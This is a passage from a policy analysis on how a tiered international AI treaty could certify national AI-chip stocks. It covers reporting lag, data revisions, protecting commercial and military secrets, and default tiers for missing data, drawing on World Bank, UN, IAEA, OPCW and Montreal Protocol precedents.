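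The first result to publish would be the share of chips that match at the first attempt. Annual totals would be almost useless for setting tiers if that share were 30 percent, as with most chemical transfers, but the case for self-reporting would be much stronger if it were close to the 28 out of 29 for the most dangerous chemicals. The second result would be the share still unexplained after, say, three months of letters and document requests. If 2 percent of the exporters' figure for State A remained unexplained, that would be 11,200 chips, still enough to decide its tier.

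A trial among willing states would mostly reveal honest errors, so it should also include deliberate omissions. In each country, a separate group could remove a known number of chips from the import list and the matching data-centre registers without telling the joint team. Some of these chips should be ordinary purchases, and others should come through a reseller in a country outside the trial. If the team found nearly all the ordinary purchases but few of the resold chips, members would know to rely on records for ordinary purchases and focus their inspectors' time on resold chips.

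## How late the figures would arrive and how much they would be revised

Writing to exporters and waiting for delivery notes takes months, and State A keeps buying chips in the meantime. The data lag is the time between the date a figure describes and the date it is certified. A revision is a change to a figure after it has been published or certified. When a stock is growing, lag always makes the certified figure too low, while a revision can raise or lower it.

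The World Bank and the United Nations have classified countries by statistics for decades, and both have had to decide how to handle old and changing data.

### The World Bank's income groups

The World Bank puts each economy into one of four groups according to its national income per head: low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high. It updates the groups every 1 July, using incomes for the previous calendar year, and a country keeps its group until the following 30 June. The Bank converts incomes to dollars at an exchange rate averaged over three years, so that a brief currency crisis doesn't move a country into a different group. The income figure is six months old when the group takes effect and eighteen months old when the Bank replaces it.

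If a government revises its income data in October, its group stays the same for the rest of that year. The Bank uses the revised data the next July and does not change the groups it assigned in earlier years.

The Bank moved Algeria from lower-middle to upper-middle income in July 2024 and gave revised national accounts as the main reason, though the economy had also grown by about 4 percent in 2023. Algerian statisticians had widened their coverage of informal business and counted more investment, which raised GDP for 2018 to 2022 by an average of 13.3 percent.

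Revisions can also show that a country crossed a threshold years before anyone noticed. The White Paper Committee's *White Paper on State of the Bangladesh Economy* (2024) reports that Bangladesh has revised its national accounts twice in about fifteen years, and that GDP rose by 13 to 15 percent on average each time. Bangladesh left the low-income group in fiscal year 2015 on the older data, but the newer data suggest it had probably passed the threshold by fiscal year 2011. The Bank may therefore have had Bangladesh in the wrong group for about four years, even though it applied its rules correctly to the data it had.

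### The UN's list of least developed countries

The UN's list of least developed countries moves more slowly. Countries on it get benefits such as duty-free access to European markets, and they lose most of these after "graduating", the UN's word for leaving. The Committee for Development Policy, a group of independent experts who advise the UN's Economic and Social Council, reviews the list every three years against three criteria:

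- national income per head
- a human assets index, which covers health and education
- an economic and environmental vulnerability index, which includes unstable exports and natural disasters

A country qualifies if it passes two of the three criteria, or if its income alone is far enough above the threshold. Once it has qualified at two reviews in a row, the committee recommends graduation, the Council endorses this, and the General Assembly takes note. A preparatory period follows, normally lasting three years. The next review is due in 2027, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, so a country that first qualified then could hardly leave before 2033.

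The data are also older than the World Bank's. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2025 Monitoring Report* on Bangladesh (February 2025) uses average income for 2021 to 2023, a period whose midpoint was more than two and a half years before the report. Its latest figure for deaths in childbirth was from 2020, and its latest figure for people living on low-lying coasts was from 2015.

Revisions between reviews are usually small by comparison. The United Nations gives Bangladesh's three-year average income at the 2024 review as $2,684. In the committee's updated series a year later, the same average was $2,724, or 1.5 percent higher.

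### Bangladesh's delayed exit

Bangladesh passed all three criteria in 2018 and again in 2021. Because of the pandemic, the committee recommended five years of preparation instead of three, which set the exit for 24 November 2026.

After a student-led uprising brought down Bangladesh's government in August 2024, the interim government asked a twelve-member panel for a white paper on the economy. Asia News Network's *Bangladesh GDP growth overstated since 1995* (2024) reported the panel's conclusion that official growth figures had been too high since 1995, whichever party was in power, and that the overstatement had grown after fiscal year 2013. Part of the panel's evidence was a World Bank study of 149 countries that predicted growth from satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase with economic activity. Between 2013 and 2019, Bangladesh's reported growth exceeded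 the prediction by 3.5 percentage points more than in earlier periods. Officials in the national accounts office told the panel that they had favoured a figure above the previous year's because they feared their superiors.

Two economists, Stefan Dercon and Nick Lea, accepted much of this but thought the white paper was too negative about the country's progress. In *Dented but still a minor miracle*, published in The Business Standard, they calculated that applying the night-light growth rates from 1995 onward would make GDP about a third smaller, at roughly $1,800 a head instead of $2,625. They knew of no country that would take such a model at face value. The panel had left estimating the level of GDP to the national accountants.

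The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025) notes that the credibility and methods of certain indicators for Bangladesh had come under scrutiny, and gives exports as an example. Officials had counted some shipments more than once, which inflated ten months of exports by about $10 billion. The central bank was under pressure to compare its export data with EU and US import data, which is another mirror comparison. Exports affect two of the eight indicators in the vulnerability index. Even so, the committee made no deduction for doubtful data, found decent margins on all three criteria and described Bangladesh as "well on track". It asked all the countries it monitors for more frequent and accurate data.

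Debapriya Bhattacharya, who chaired the white paper panel, reached the same practical conclusion. He proposed a commission to examine the country's statistics and said that until it was set up, people should rely on the existing data, which showed that Bangladesh met every criterion (The Daily Ittefaq, *Debapriya outlines 2-yr economic plan*, 2024). He is also a member of the UN committee and leads its monitoring of graduating countries (The Daily Star, *LDC exit should drive structural transformation of Bangladesh’s economy*, 2025).

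Bangladesh's newly elected government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked the next day for a three-year delay, citing nine shocks. According to LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026), the committee had considered four of them by 2024, including the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and had decided then that they did not justify a delay. The newer shocks included the war in Iran, which threatened the country's gas supply, and irregularities in its banks.

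The committee's crisis assessment, completed in May, again found wide margins:

| Criterion | Needed to graduate | 2025 report | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | At least $1,306 | $2,899 | $2,921 |
| Human assets | At least 66 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| Vulnerability | At most 32 | 22.1 | 23.7 |

The committee's monitoring report gives the income threshold as $1,346, while its annual report for the same year gives $1,306. Bangladesh's income was more than twice either figure. Nepal's, at $1,404, was 4 percent above the first and 7 percent above the second. A treaty that reclassifies states automatically needs to publish its threshold in one place.

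According to Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms*, the committee saw very little risk of Bangladesh falling below any threshold in the near or medium term. It accepted that an extension would be appropriate if the government made progress on reforms, but preferred a shorter one than the government wanted. It argued that staying on the list longer would delay the benefits of leaving, such as less dependence on trade preferences. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) reported that the committee also acknowledged that all five earlier extensions for other countries had lasted three years.

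On 21 July the Economic and Social Council took note of these conclusions and recommended that the General Assembly act before the November deadline, according to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*. On 29 October the Assembly gave Bangladesh and Nepal the full three years, until 24 November 2029. Uruguay introduced the resolution for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The Assembly adopted it by voice vote and nobody spoke against it, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister, who is the Assembly's president this session, presided.

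### What the statistics settled and what the vote settled

Bangladesh qualified because of its statistics, and the doubts about them did not change the result. Dercon and Lea's figure of $1,800 is still well above the income threshold, though it measures GDP rather than national income. Similarly, according to the white paper, Bangladesh would still be above the World Bank's low-income group if its income per head were $1,000 lower. Even if Bangladesh had failed on income, it could have qualified on the other two criteria.

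The exit date was a political decision. The certified scores hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and the expert body that produced them wanted a shorter delay. The Assembly could choose three years because the rules let its members set the date. By contrast, the Assembly was responding to a change in the data when it deferred Angola's exit indefinitely in 2023, after falling oil prices had pulled the country's indicators below the thresholds.

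If an AI treaty lets its members defer a reclassification, they will use that power, probably for reasons that have little to do with chip counts. Suppose State A had a certified total of 1,010,000 H100-equivalents and won a three-year deferral. If it kept growing at its earlier rate of 34 percent a year, it would have 2.4 million when the heavier duties began. A treaty meant to make reclassification automatic should either omit this power or limit deferrals to a few months.

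Bangladesh was also an easy case because it was so far above the thresholds. State A declared 820,000, which is only 18 percent below 1,000,000. An upward revision of 13 to 15 percent, as in Bangladesh's national accounts, would raise that figure to between 927,000 and 943,000, still in the lower tier. The same revision to a declaration of 880,000 would give between 994,000 and 1,012,000, so the tier would depend on where in that range the revised figure fell.

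### How far an old count falls behind

The effect of lag is easy to calculate if the stock grows at a steady rate:

present stock = certified figure × (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years).

If State A's stock grows 2.5 times a year and the certifier takes nine months, then

820,000 × 2.5^0.75 = 820,000 × 1.99 = 1.63 million.

On the day the certifier places State A in the lower tier, State A has almost twice the certified number of chips and is far above the threshold, even though nobody has lied or miscounted.

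The factor of 2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in worldwide chip sales, but the treaty would count stocks. If sales kept growing at that rate, the world's stock would eventually grow at the same rate, though a single country's stock could grow much faster or slower. Sales growth has already slowed since 2023, and shortages of electricity or memory chips could slow it further. The table therefore shows State A's actual stock on the day someone certifies 820,000 in three cases: State A's own growth of 34 percent, an invented slowdown to a factor of 1.8, and Epoch AI's factor of 2.5.

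| Yearly growth factor | 1 month's lag | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 840,000 | 882,000 | 1.02 million | 1.27 million |
| 1.8 | 861,000 | 950,000 | 1.27 million | 1.98 million |
| 2.5 | 885,000 | 1.03 million | 1.63 million | 3.24 million |

State A would cross the threshold within a nine-month lag even at the slowest growth rate, and after about eleven weeks at the fastest.

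The lag at certification is only part of the delay, because the figure then stays in force until the next one replaces it. With yearly counts and a nine-month lag, a figure is 21 months old when it is replaced. Growing 2.5-fold a year, State A would by then have about 4.1 million H100-equivalents and still be in the lower tier. With quarterly counts and a three-month lag, a figure would be six months old when replaced, and State A would have about 1.3 million. Both more frequent counts and faster certification therefore reduce the delay.

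For income data, by contrast, revisions matter more than a few months' delay. Bangladesh's income per head, as the UN committee measures it, rose by 6 percent between the 2024 and 2025 figures, so a revision of 13 to 15 percent equals about two years of growth. For chips growing 2.5-fold a year, a two-month delay causes a larger error than either revision of Bangladesh's GDP. The World Bank can reasonably keep a country in the same income group for a year, but a chip treaty that copied this rule would often leave states in the wrong tier.

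### How fast each certifier could work

Nobody has certified a national chip total, so the lags below are rough guesses based on the nearest precedents.

| Certifier | Likely lag | Nearest precedent | Likely revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| States themselves | 3 to 9 months | The ozone treaty's nine-month deadline, which some parties miss | Corrections, mostly from states whose first figure broke a limit |
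| Secretariat | The lag of its data source, plus some weeks | The WTO's July 2017 note used incomes up to 2015 | Those of its source, unless the treaty freezes old values as the WTO does |
| Inspectorate | 6 to 12 months | The IAEA reports its conclusions for one year around the middle of the next | Small for sites that inspectors have counted |
| Statistical surveillance | 3 months, or about 16 more in a dispute | IMF rules on quarterly GDP and on breaches | Regular small ones, and large ones when methods change |
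| Compute trackers | 1 to 3 months | Epoch AI used August images for an estimate it published in November | Sometimes very large, as with Amazon's Trainium2 chips |

An inspectorate could get faster with practice, because its staff could count the largest sites continuously and update the total from delivery records. But the first full count would take much longer than the table suggests.

Self-reporting could be quicker than the ozone precedent implies. A cloud company knows what is in its data centres because it bills customers for using them, and a government could require a report within a month. Figures would arrive more slowly for chips that nobody has a reason to keep good records of, such as those in storage or at small resellers.

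### Speed against accuracy

Suppose that inspectors produce a perfect count nine months late, while a tracker produces a rough estimate after three months. If Epoch AI's usual margin for a single site, a factor of 1.4, also held for a national total, an estimate at the low end of that range would understate the present stock by

1.4 × (yearly growth factor)^0.25,

while the perfect count would understate it by

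(yearly growth factor)^0.75.

A perfect but older count by inspectors and the tracker's low estimate fall equally short of the present stock when the stock roughly doubles each year (a factor of 1.96). If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the inspectors' count is too low by a factor of 1.99 and the tracker's estimate by 1.76, so the tracker's estimate is closer. At State A's growth factor of 1.34, the inspectors' count is too low by a factor of 1.25 and the tracker's estimate by 1.51, so the inspectors' count is closer.

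This comparison favors trackers because it leaves out the sites they miss. It also ignores a legal advantage of the old count: State A would find it harder to dispute a count of chips that inspectors saw on 31 December than an estimate with a wide margin of error. Duties will probably have to depend on the slower figure even when the faster one is more accurate.

The members could compensate by setting the threshold lower. If they want the heavier duties to begin when a state really has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, expect growth of 2.5 times a year and know that certification takes nine months, they should set the line at

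1,000,000 ÷ 1.99 = about 503,000.

With a three-month lag, the line could be about 795,000. State A's 820,000 would put it in the upper tier under either line. But a state that bought 600,000 and then stopped growing would have upper-tier duties under the first line without ever reaching the size the members were worried about. Faster certification would spare it those duties, so smaller states also have a reason to want quick reporting.

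The alternative is to certify a projection, multiplying each state's last count by its recent growth. I think this would be a mistake, because State A would take on duties for chips it had not bought, and states would argue about the growth rate instead of the count, which is much harder to dispute.

The treaty needs a date after which revising a figure can no longer change a past classification. The World Bank's rule is a good model because a later revision affects only the next classification. This cutoff should apply only to honest revisions, and the treaty should treat false declarations as the IMF's rules do.

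### What would settle it

The trial reconciliation among a few willing governments could measure most of this at little extra cost. Each government would report its chip stock for the same date three times, after 30 days, 90 days and nine months. Trackers would publish their estimates for that date within the first 90 days, and inspectors would count the chips at a sample of sites to check the final totals.

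The organisers could then compare how much the total changed between the 30-day and nine-month reports with how much the stock grew over the same nine months. If the first reports were within 5 percent of the final ones and the stock had grown by 50 percent, the treaty should allow early figures to be certified and corrected later. If the first reports were 30 percent too low and the stock had grown by only 10 percent, it would be better to wait for the inspectors. Growth in chip stocks could slow within a few years, so members should repeat the comparison each time they review the thresholds.

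## How commercial and military figures could be kept secret

If State A moves up a tier, it will want to know why, and its rivals will want an explanation if it doesn't. Publishing the records behind its national total would be the simplest way to explain the result, but it would reveal how many chips each company sold, how much capacity each cloud firm has and, if military chips count, where the army keeps its computers. Companies that expect a survey to reveal such details may refuse to answer or give wrong figures, so weak secrecy would also make the total less accurate.

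*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declarations of who owns chips from declarations of what the chips are doing. Declarations of use are much more sensitive commercially, because they would contain trained models and algorithms, which are an AI company's most valuable property. A competitor could do less with a list of data centres. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is more reassuring for large data centres, which satellites can see anyway, than for a military cluster that is safe mainly because nobody has found it.

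A treaty that sets tiers by national compute holdings can leave models and algorithms alone. How much else outsiders would have to see depends on the certifier:

| Certifier | What outsiders would need to see | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|
| States themselves | The national total | A dominant supplier |
| Secretariat | Totals by chip type, owner and renter | Cloud companies |
| Inspectorate | A register of every site, and the inside of some sites | Armed forces |
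| Statistical surveillance | The counting method and a sample of company returns | Cloud companies |
| Compute trackers | Nothing confidential | Anyone whose sites the trackers find and publish |

### Why a national total can expose a supplier

A national total can reveal a company's sales, even without naming it, if that company supplied most of the chips. Statistics offices have the same problem when they publish, say, the turnover of all mining companies in a region with one large mine. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) covers the rules offices use to decide when a total is unsafe to publish. The online chapter on such totals, sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data*, recommends the p% rule, which also appears in Irish guidance, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen).

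The rule assumes that the person best placed to work out the largest contributor's figure is the second-largest contributor, who can subtract its own figure from the total. A total is unsafe if

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest.

Suppose three suppliers account for State A's 820,000 H100-equivalents, with 700,000, 90,000 and 30,000. At p = 10,

820,000 − 700,000 − 90,000 = 30,000, which is less than 10 percent of 700,000, or 70,000.

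The total is therefore unsafe, because the supplier that sold 90,000 can work out that the largest supplier sold at most 820,000 − 90,000 = 730,000, which is only about 4 percent above the true figure. The same calculation works for cloud firms if one of them owns most of the country's chips.

Some offices use a simpler rule that would miss this. They withhold a total only if one contributor accounts for more than 90 percent of it, and State A's largest supplier accounts for 85 percent.

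Statistics offices also keep the value of p secret, which a treaty body would find difficult. Suppose the smallest supplier had sold 80,000 instead of 30,000. The total of 870,000 would pass the test at p = 10, because 80,000 is more than 10 percent of the largest supplier's 700,000. The supplier with 90,000 could subtract its own sales from the total and get an upper limit of 780,000 for the largest supplier, which is 11 percent too high. But if it knew that the total had passed at p = 10, it could divide 780,000 by 1.1 and get 709,000, which is just over 1 percent too high. Members who want to write every rule into the treaty should probably leave this number to the staff.

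Withholding one line of a table often fails for a similar reason. If State A publishes its total of 820,000 and a civilian line of 640,000, anyone can work out that its armed forces have 180,000. To hide the military line, State A would have to withhold the total or the civilian line as well.

Trackers already estimate suppliers' worldwide sales, but they know much less about which countries the chips went to, so a competitor would still learn something from an official national total.

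### Confidential records at the IAEA

Iran has complained for two decades about how the IAEA handles secrets. One of its letters, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), quotes the rules on information in Iran's safeguards agreement. Under that agreement, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it for their work, but not to any other state, organisation or person. It can publish a summary of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

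Iran can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so the documents never leave the country. The same arrangement would suit the military part of a chip register. Inspectors could read that part in a guarded room in State A's capital, choose a few entries to check, and leave with one certified number.

The agency has been less successful at keeping its reports secret. In its letter, Iran says that more than 1,000 people from member governments can open confidential reports on the agency's website, and that the press often has them before the board meets. Iran is not a neutral source, but recent news coverage supports its complaint about the press. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) described a confidential report on Iran in June. In November, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about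 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described another on the day the agency released it to governments. A public website also has a copy of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016), which is marked for restricted distribution.

Governments may also steal confidential information that they aren't allowed to see. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the head of the IAEA said in June 2025 that Iran had collected and studied the agency's confidential documents several years earlier. The agency said it had "conclusive evidence". Last month, Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief had accused the IAEA head of passing information to Iran's enemies. Even if that accusation is baseless, it gives any government that believes it a reason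 to keep inspectors out.

The documents leaked to the press were reports sent to many governments, not the accounting records that states file. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore assume that anything sent to all members will become public, and put the serial numbers and addresses in records that are not sent to all of them.

### Secrecy classes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical weapons treaty has more detailed rules. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires a classification system, and the policy in OPCW (2017) divides confidential information into three classes: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The state that supplies the information chooses its class, and OPCW staff can't lower it without that state's written consent. One of the policy's examples of Highly Protected information is a list of a company's customers and the quantities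 it sold them, which is much like what a supplier would enter in a chip register.

The staff record every access to a confidential file, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee can see its information. As far as possible, files must not directly identify the facility they describe. Some plans and photographs can stay locked up at the inspected plant. The organisation can tell the public in general terms how the treaty is working, but it needs a state's consent to publish information about that state.

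A secrecy class determines how people must protect a file, but not who may see it. Every member routinely gets the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying, including Highly Protected data. A state also may not use a secrecy class to hide a violation. An AI treaty needs both rules, because otherwise State A could classify its total and its rivals would have nothing to check.

The best-documented breach followed an investigation into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), an inspector who had been told not to contact outsiders asked university professors to help with his own study. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it also held Highly Protected documents and images. A version of his study, which challenged the official findings,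 appeared on a website in May 2019. A second former inspector had kept discussing secret details with staff after he left. The investigators found both men in serious breach but lacked evidence that either had sent the study to the website. The organisation responded with more training and yearly written declarations by its staff.

A register of every AI chip in State A would fit on a USB drive, so one inspector could copy and leak it. Training would not stop an inspector who believed he was right to break the rules, so it would be safer if no one person could copy the whole register.

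### Publishing only the tier

The easiest protection is to announce only that State A's total is below 1,000,000. The supplier that sold 90,000 could then conclude only that the largest supplier sold less than 910,000, which is 30 percent above the actual figure. This needs no new technology and could start on the treaty's first day.

Disclosing only the tier works less well if the treaty has many narrow tiers. With another line at 850,000, the same supplier would get an upper limit of 760,000, less than 9 percent above the true figure. Whoever certifies the tier also still has to see the figures, so the other members would have to trust that person or body completely. Cryptography could reduce the trust they need.

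### Sealed digital commitments

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same one. When State A files its register, it could publish a fingerprint of each entry:

fingerprint = hash(entry, long random number).

The random number stops rivals from guessing an entry and checking the guess against the fingerprint. If another member challenges the entry for one data centre, State A reveals that entry and its random number, and anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint. State A could also combine 100,000 fingerprints into a single one. To reveal one entry, it would then need to supply only 17 other fingerprints, and the remaining entries would stay secret.

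This would stop State A from rewriting its register after learning which site the inspectors had picked, but it would not show that the register was true. State A could seal a false entry as easily as an honest one, and inspectors would have no entry to open for a warehouse that State A had not declared.

The basic tool is ready, and web browsers use it to check websites' identities. Researchers at Princeton proposed using it in 2019 for nuclear declarations that a state would open step by step. A more advanced version lets people add up sealed numbers and prove that the sum is below 1,000,000 without opening any of them. Some cryptocurrencies use similar proofs to hide payment amounts, but a treaty body would need outside experts to check the software.

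### Joint calculation on encrypted inputs

Several parties can also compute a total together without showing one another their figures. In the simplest method, each supplier splits its figure into three random pieces and sends one piece to each of three computers, which different parties run:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Supplier's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 | 412,000 | 95,000 | 193,000 | 700,000 |
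| Supplier 2 | 31,000 | −140,000 | 199,000 | 90,000 |
| Supplier 3 | −250,000 | 265,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Sum | 193,000 | 220,000 | 407,000 | 820,000 |

Each computer adds up its own column and announces only the sum, and the three sums add up to 820,000. Real systems use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a single piece reveals nothing about the figure it came from. The three operators could reconstruct every figure if they pooled their pieces, so State A, a rival and the treaty body might each run one of the computers.

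Splitting the figures into pieces held by different computers hides each figure, but publishing the total can still reveal information. If the total is 820,000, a supplier that reported 90,000 can subtract its own figure and learn that the others add up to 730,000. The computers should therefore compare the total with the threshold while it is still in pieces, and announce only "below" or "above".

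Danish sugar beet farmers used joint calculation to run an auction in 2008, and employers in Boston later used it to measure pay gaps without revealing their payrolls. Adding a few dozen company totals would be no harder. A related method lets two parties find which serial numbers appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest, which would help exporters who don't want to reveal their customers. Neither method can detect false entries, so someone still has to audit the figures companies enter.

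### Hardware that reveals only a verdict

Baker and colleagues cover the harder problem of how rivals could check the use of thousands of AI chips without stealing each other's models. Their main tool is Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips. Both sides inspect a program in advance, load encrypted data into it, and get back only a small result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. They also suggest that both sides guard a small group of computers that would take in a lot of information and let very little out.

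One study, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, identifies six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI. Three use technology built into AI chips or attached to them, and a cheater could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

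Certifying a chip total is far easier than checking what a model learned, because it takes only addition. A cheap, simple computer in a guarded room would do, and both sides could take it apart afterwards. Britain and Norway built a comparable prototype for checking nuclear warheads. It measures radiation and shows inspectors only a red or green light. Of Baker and colleagues' six approaches, whistleblowers would help most with State A's missing warehouse, because an employee may know about chips that were never in the register.

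### Audited compute disclosures

Two proposals from last month would have AI companies publish how they use their computing power while keeping the details private. Both are meant to slow AI development, not to classify states. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report what share of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audit.

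*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs each job's chip type, hours used, user and, for most jobs, model and data. The company sorts the jobs into categories and might publish each category's share of compute every two weeks. In one invented example, 64 percent goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers and 7 percent is idle. The company also publishes its method, an estimate of its error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, but the auditor sees far more than the public does.

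These shares would hide the number of chips a company has, which a tiered treaty needs. A company could publish a share of 64 percent without revealing whether it had 100,000 chips or a million. But Lifland argues that auditors must also verify the company's stock of chips, since it could otherwise do forbidden work on hardware they don't know about. Governments could ask the same auditors to certify each company's stock privately, then add up the totals in a joint calculation.

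Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company determined to cheat, and argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If audits of chip stocks were equally accurate, State A's declared 820,000 could really be about 870,000 at most, well below the threshold. A declaration of 960,000 could really be 1,018,000, so a state that close to the threshold would also need inspectors. Company audits would also miss any cluster an army runs for itself.

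### Evidence that State A may not see

All these methods protect State A's secrets from other countries. The evidence against State A may also include secrets that others want to keep from it, such as a satellite image from a rival's intelligence agency or the name of an employee who reported the warehouse.

From 2005, other governments gave the IAEA documents that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, but some of those governments would not let the agency give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency complained that the restrictions made it harder to discuss the allegations with Iran, and its board did not close the matter until December 2015.

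Secrecy also makes it harder to convince outsiders. After the leak about Douma, the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW (2020) sent a list of questions and asked for public answers. In a statement published by the United Nations (2020), a former inspector said that the team had seriously doubted that a chemical attack took place. The OPCW replied that the inspector behind the leaked study had never seen the witness interviews, laboratory results or expert assessments. Outsiders had not seen all the evidence either, so they had to decide whom to trust.

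Courts have set limits on secret evidence against individuals. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the rights of several terrorism suspects by detaining them largely on evidence they could not answer, even though security-cleared lawyers had seen it. A state facing a licensing law has much less at stake than a person in prison, and it has diplomats and laboratories to defend itself. But it would have the same difficulty answering a claim that it has 190,000 more chips at an unspecified location.

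State A should not be reclassified on evidence it cannot see, and in most cases this could be avoided. A secret tip, like a gap in the chip balance, could trigger an inspection, and State A's tier would depend on what the inspectors counted with its officials present. State A would never learn who gave the tip, but it could challenge every chip counted. The other members would see the new tier and how many sites the inspectors had visited. If they wanted more detail, a few experts from different countries could read the full file in a guarded room.

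### A trial with competitors as readers

An experiment could settle the dispute over how much to publish. A willing country could collect real chip totals from its suppliers and cloud firms, then hire industry analysts to estimate the largest supplier's share. They would make one estimate from public sources, another after learning the country's tier and a third after learning its total. If learning the total cut their typical error from 40 percent to 4, only the tier should be published. If it made little difference, the companies would be asking to protect information that analysts could already infer. Armed forces would probably not share real data, so the organisers could invent a military register and ask former intelligence officers what they could infer from versions with different levels of detail.

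A second experiment could test the summaries that states would get in a dispute. The organisers would invent twenty cases, give one panel the full evidence and another only the summaries, and ask both which tier each state belonged in. If the panels disagreed in more than one or two cases, the summaries would contain too little information for a state to defend itself or for its rivals to accept the result.

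## What tier a state holds while its data are missing or disputed

State A might miss the deadline for its declaration, or the certifier might reject its declared figure of 820,000. State A's duties for the coming year still depend on its tier, so the treaty needs a default. This can be a provisional classification, a tier assigned for a limited time while the data are missing or disputed.

Suppose State A's last certified figure was 610,000 H100-equivalents, which put it in the lower tier, and this year it files nothing. If it stays in the lower tier until it files, it can avoid the heavier duties by not filing, even if it actually has 1,010,000. Not filing is safer for State A than reporting a false figure, which could later be disproved.

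### Four defaults and State A's incentives

The treaty could keep State A in its old tier, assume that it belongs in the upper tier, use an outsider's estimate, or leave it unclassified. State A's reasons to file depend on the default and on what it really has:

| Default | If State A has 820,000 | If State A has 1,010,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old, lower tier | It gains nothing by filing | Silence spares it the heavier duties |
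| Assume the upper tier | It files, to get back to the lower tier | It gains nothing by filing the truth, but might by filing a false figure |
| Use an outside estimate | It files if the estimate is above 1,000,000 | It stays silent if the estimate is below 1,000,000 |
| Leave it unclassified, with no duties | Silence spares it even the yearly report | Silence spares it every duty |

If a state is assumed to be in the upper tier while its data are missing, it gains nothing by withholding them, but it has more reason to declare a false figure. Suppose the heavier duties cost State A 100 units a year. If it falsely declares 820,000 and is not caught, it avoids that cost. If inspectors have an even chance of detecting the lie, its average cost is half the sum of 100 and the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 100 before an honest declaration costs less. With an 80 percent chance of detection,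 a penalty above 25 is enough.

The same default would be unreasonable for a country with 2,000 chips and a five-person statistics office, which would have to accept inspections and pass a licensing law because an official missed a deadline. Using an estimate avoids this, since any sensible estimate for that country would be far below the threshold.

### Temporary classes under the ozone treaty

The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which uses a numerical threshold to define a class of countries with lighter obligations. Under *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat), a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year of the main CFCs and halons could delay its cuts in those chemicals by ten years. A country could qualify when it joined or at any later time until 1 January 1999. It could also get money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which richer countries paid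 into.

Nobody could apply the threshold without data, and many governments had none. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, counted 51 developing countries whose baseline data were overdue in 1994. The secretariat had used its own estimates to decide which side of the threshold some countries were on.

That year the members set rules for this practice in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*. The secretariat could temporarily place a developing country in either class, using whatever information it had. A country could stay in the lighter class on this basis for two years. After that it had to report, though it could get up to two more years if it had asked the treaty's committees for help.

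A second deadline came one year after the fund had approved a country's national programme and money for its ozone office. A country that had not reported its baseline data by then lost the lighter class, unless the members decided otherwise. This is a sensible way to treat poor countries, because it excuses missing data only until they have the means to collect it.

The members also decided which effects of a temporary class would last. If a country turned out to belong in the heavier class, the fund would keep paying for projects it had already approved but would approve no new ones. If a country had started in the heavier class and moved to the lighter one, it no longer owed contributions for the years covered by the move and could use the rest of its ten-year delay.

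Protecting approved projects was harmless in the ozone treaty because those projects reduced the use of the chemicals. A similar rule for chip orders would be risky because State A could sign contracts for 300,000 chips while provisionally in the lower tier, then take delivery after its reclassification. An AI treaty could protect building permits but not chip orders.

Finally, a country could correct a year's data, with a note explaining why, but the correction could not change its class for that year. This stops a government from rewriting its figures to escape a class it dislikes. It also means a country that reported too little keeps the lighter class for that year even after admitting the mistake. An AI treaty would therefore need an exception for false declarations, like the one in the IMF's rules.

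### What happened to the countries

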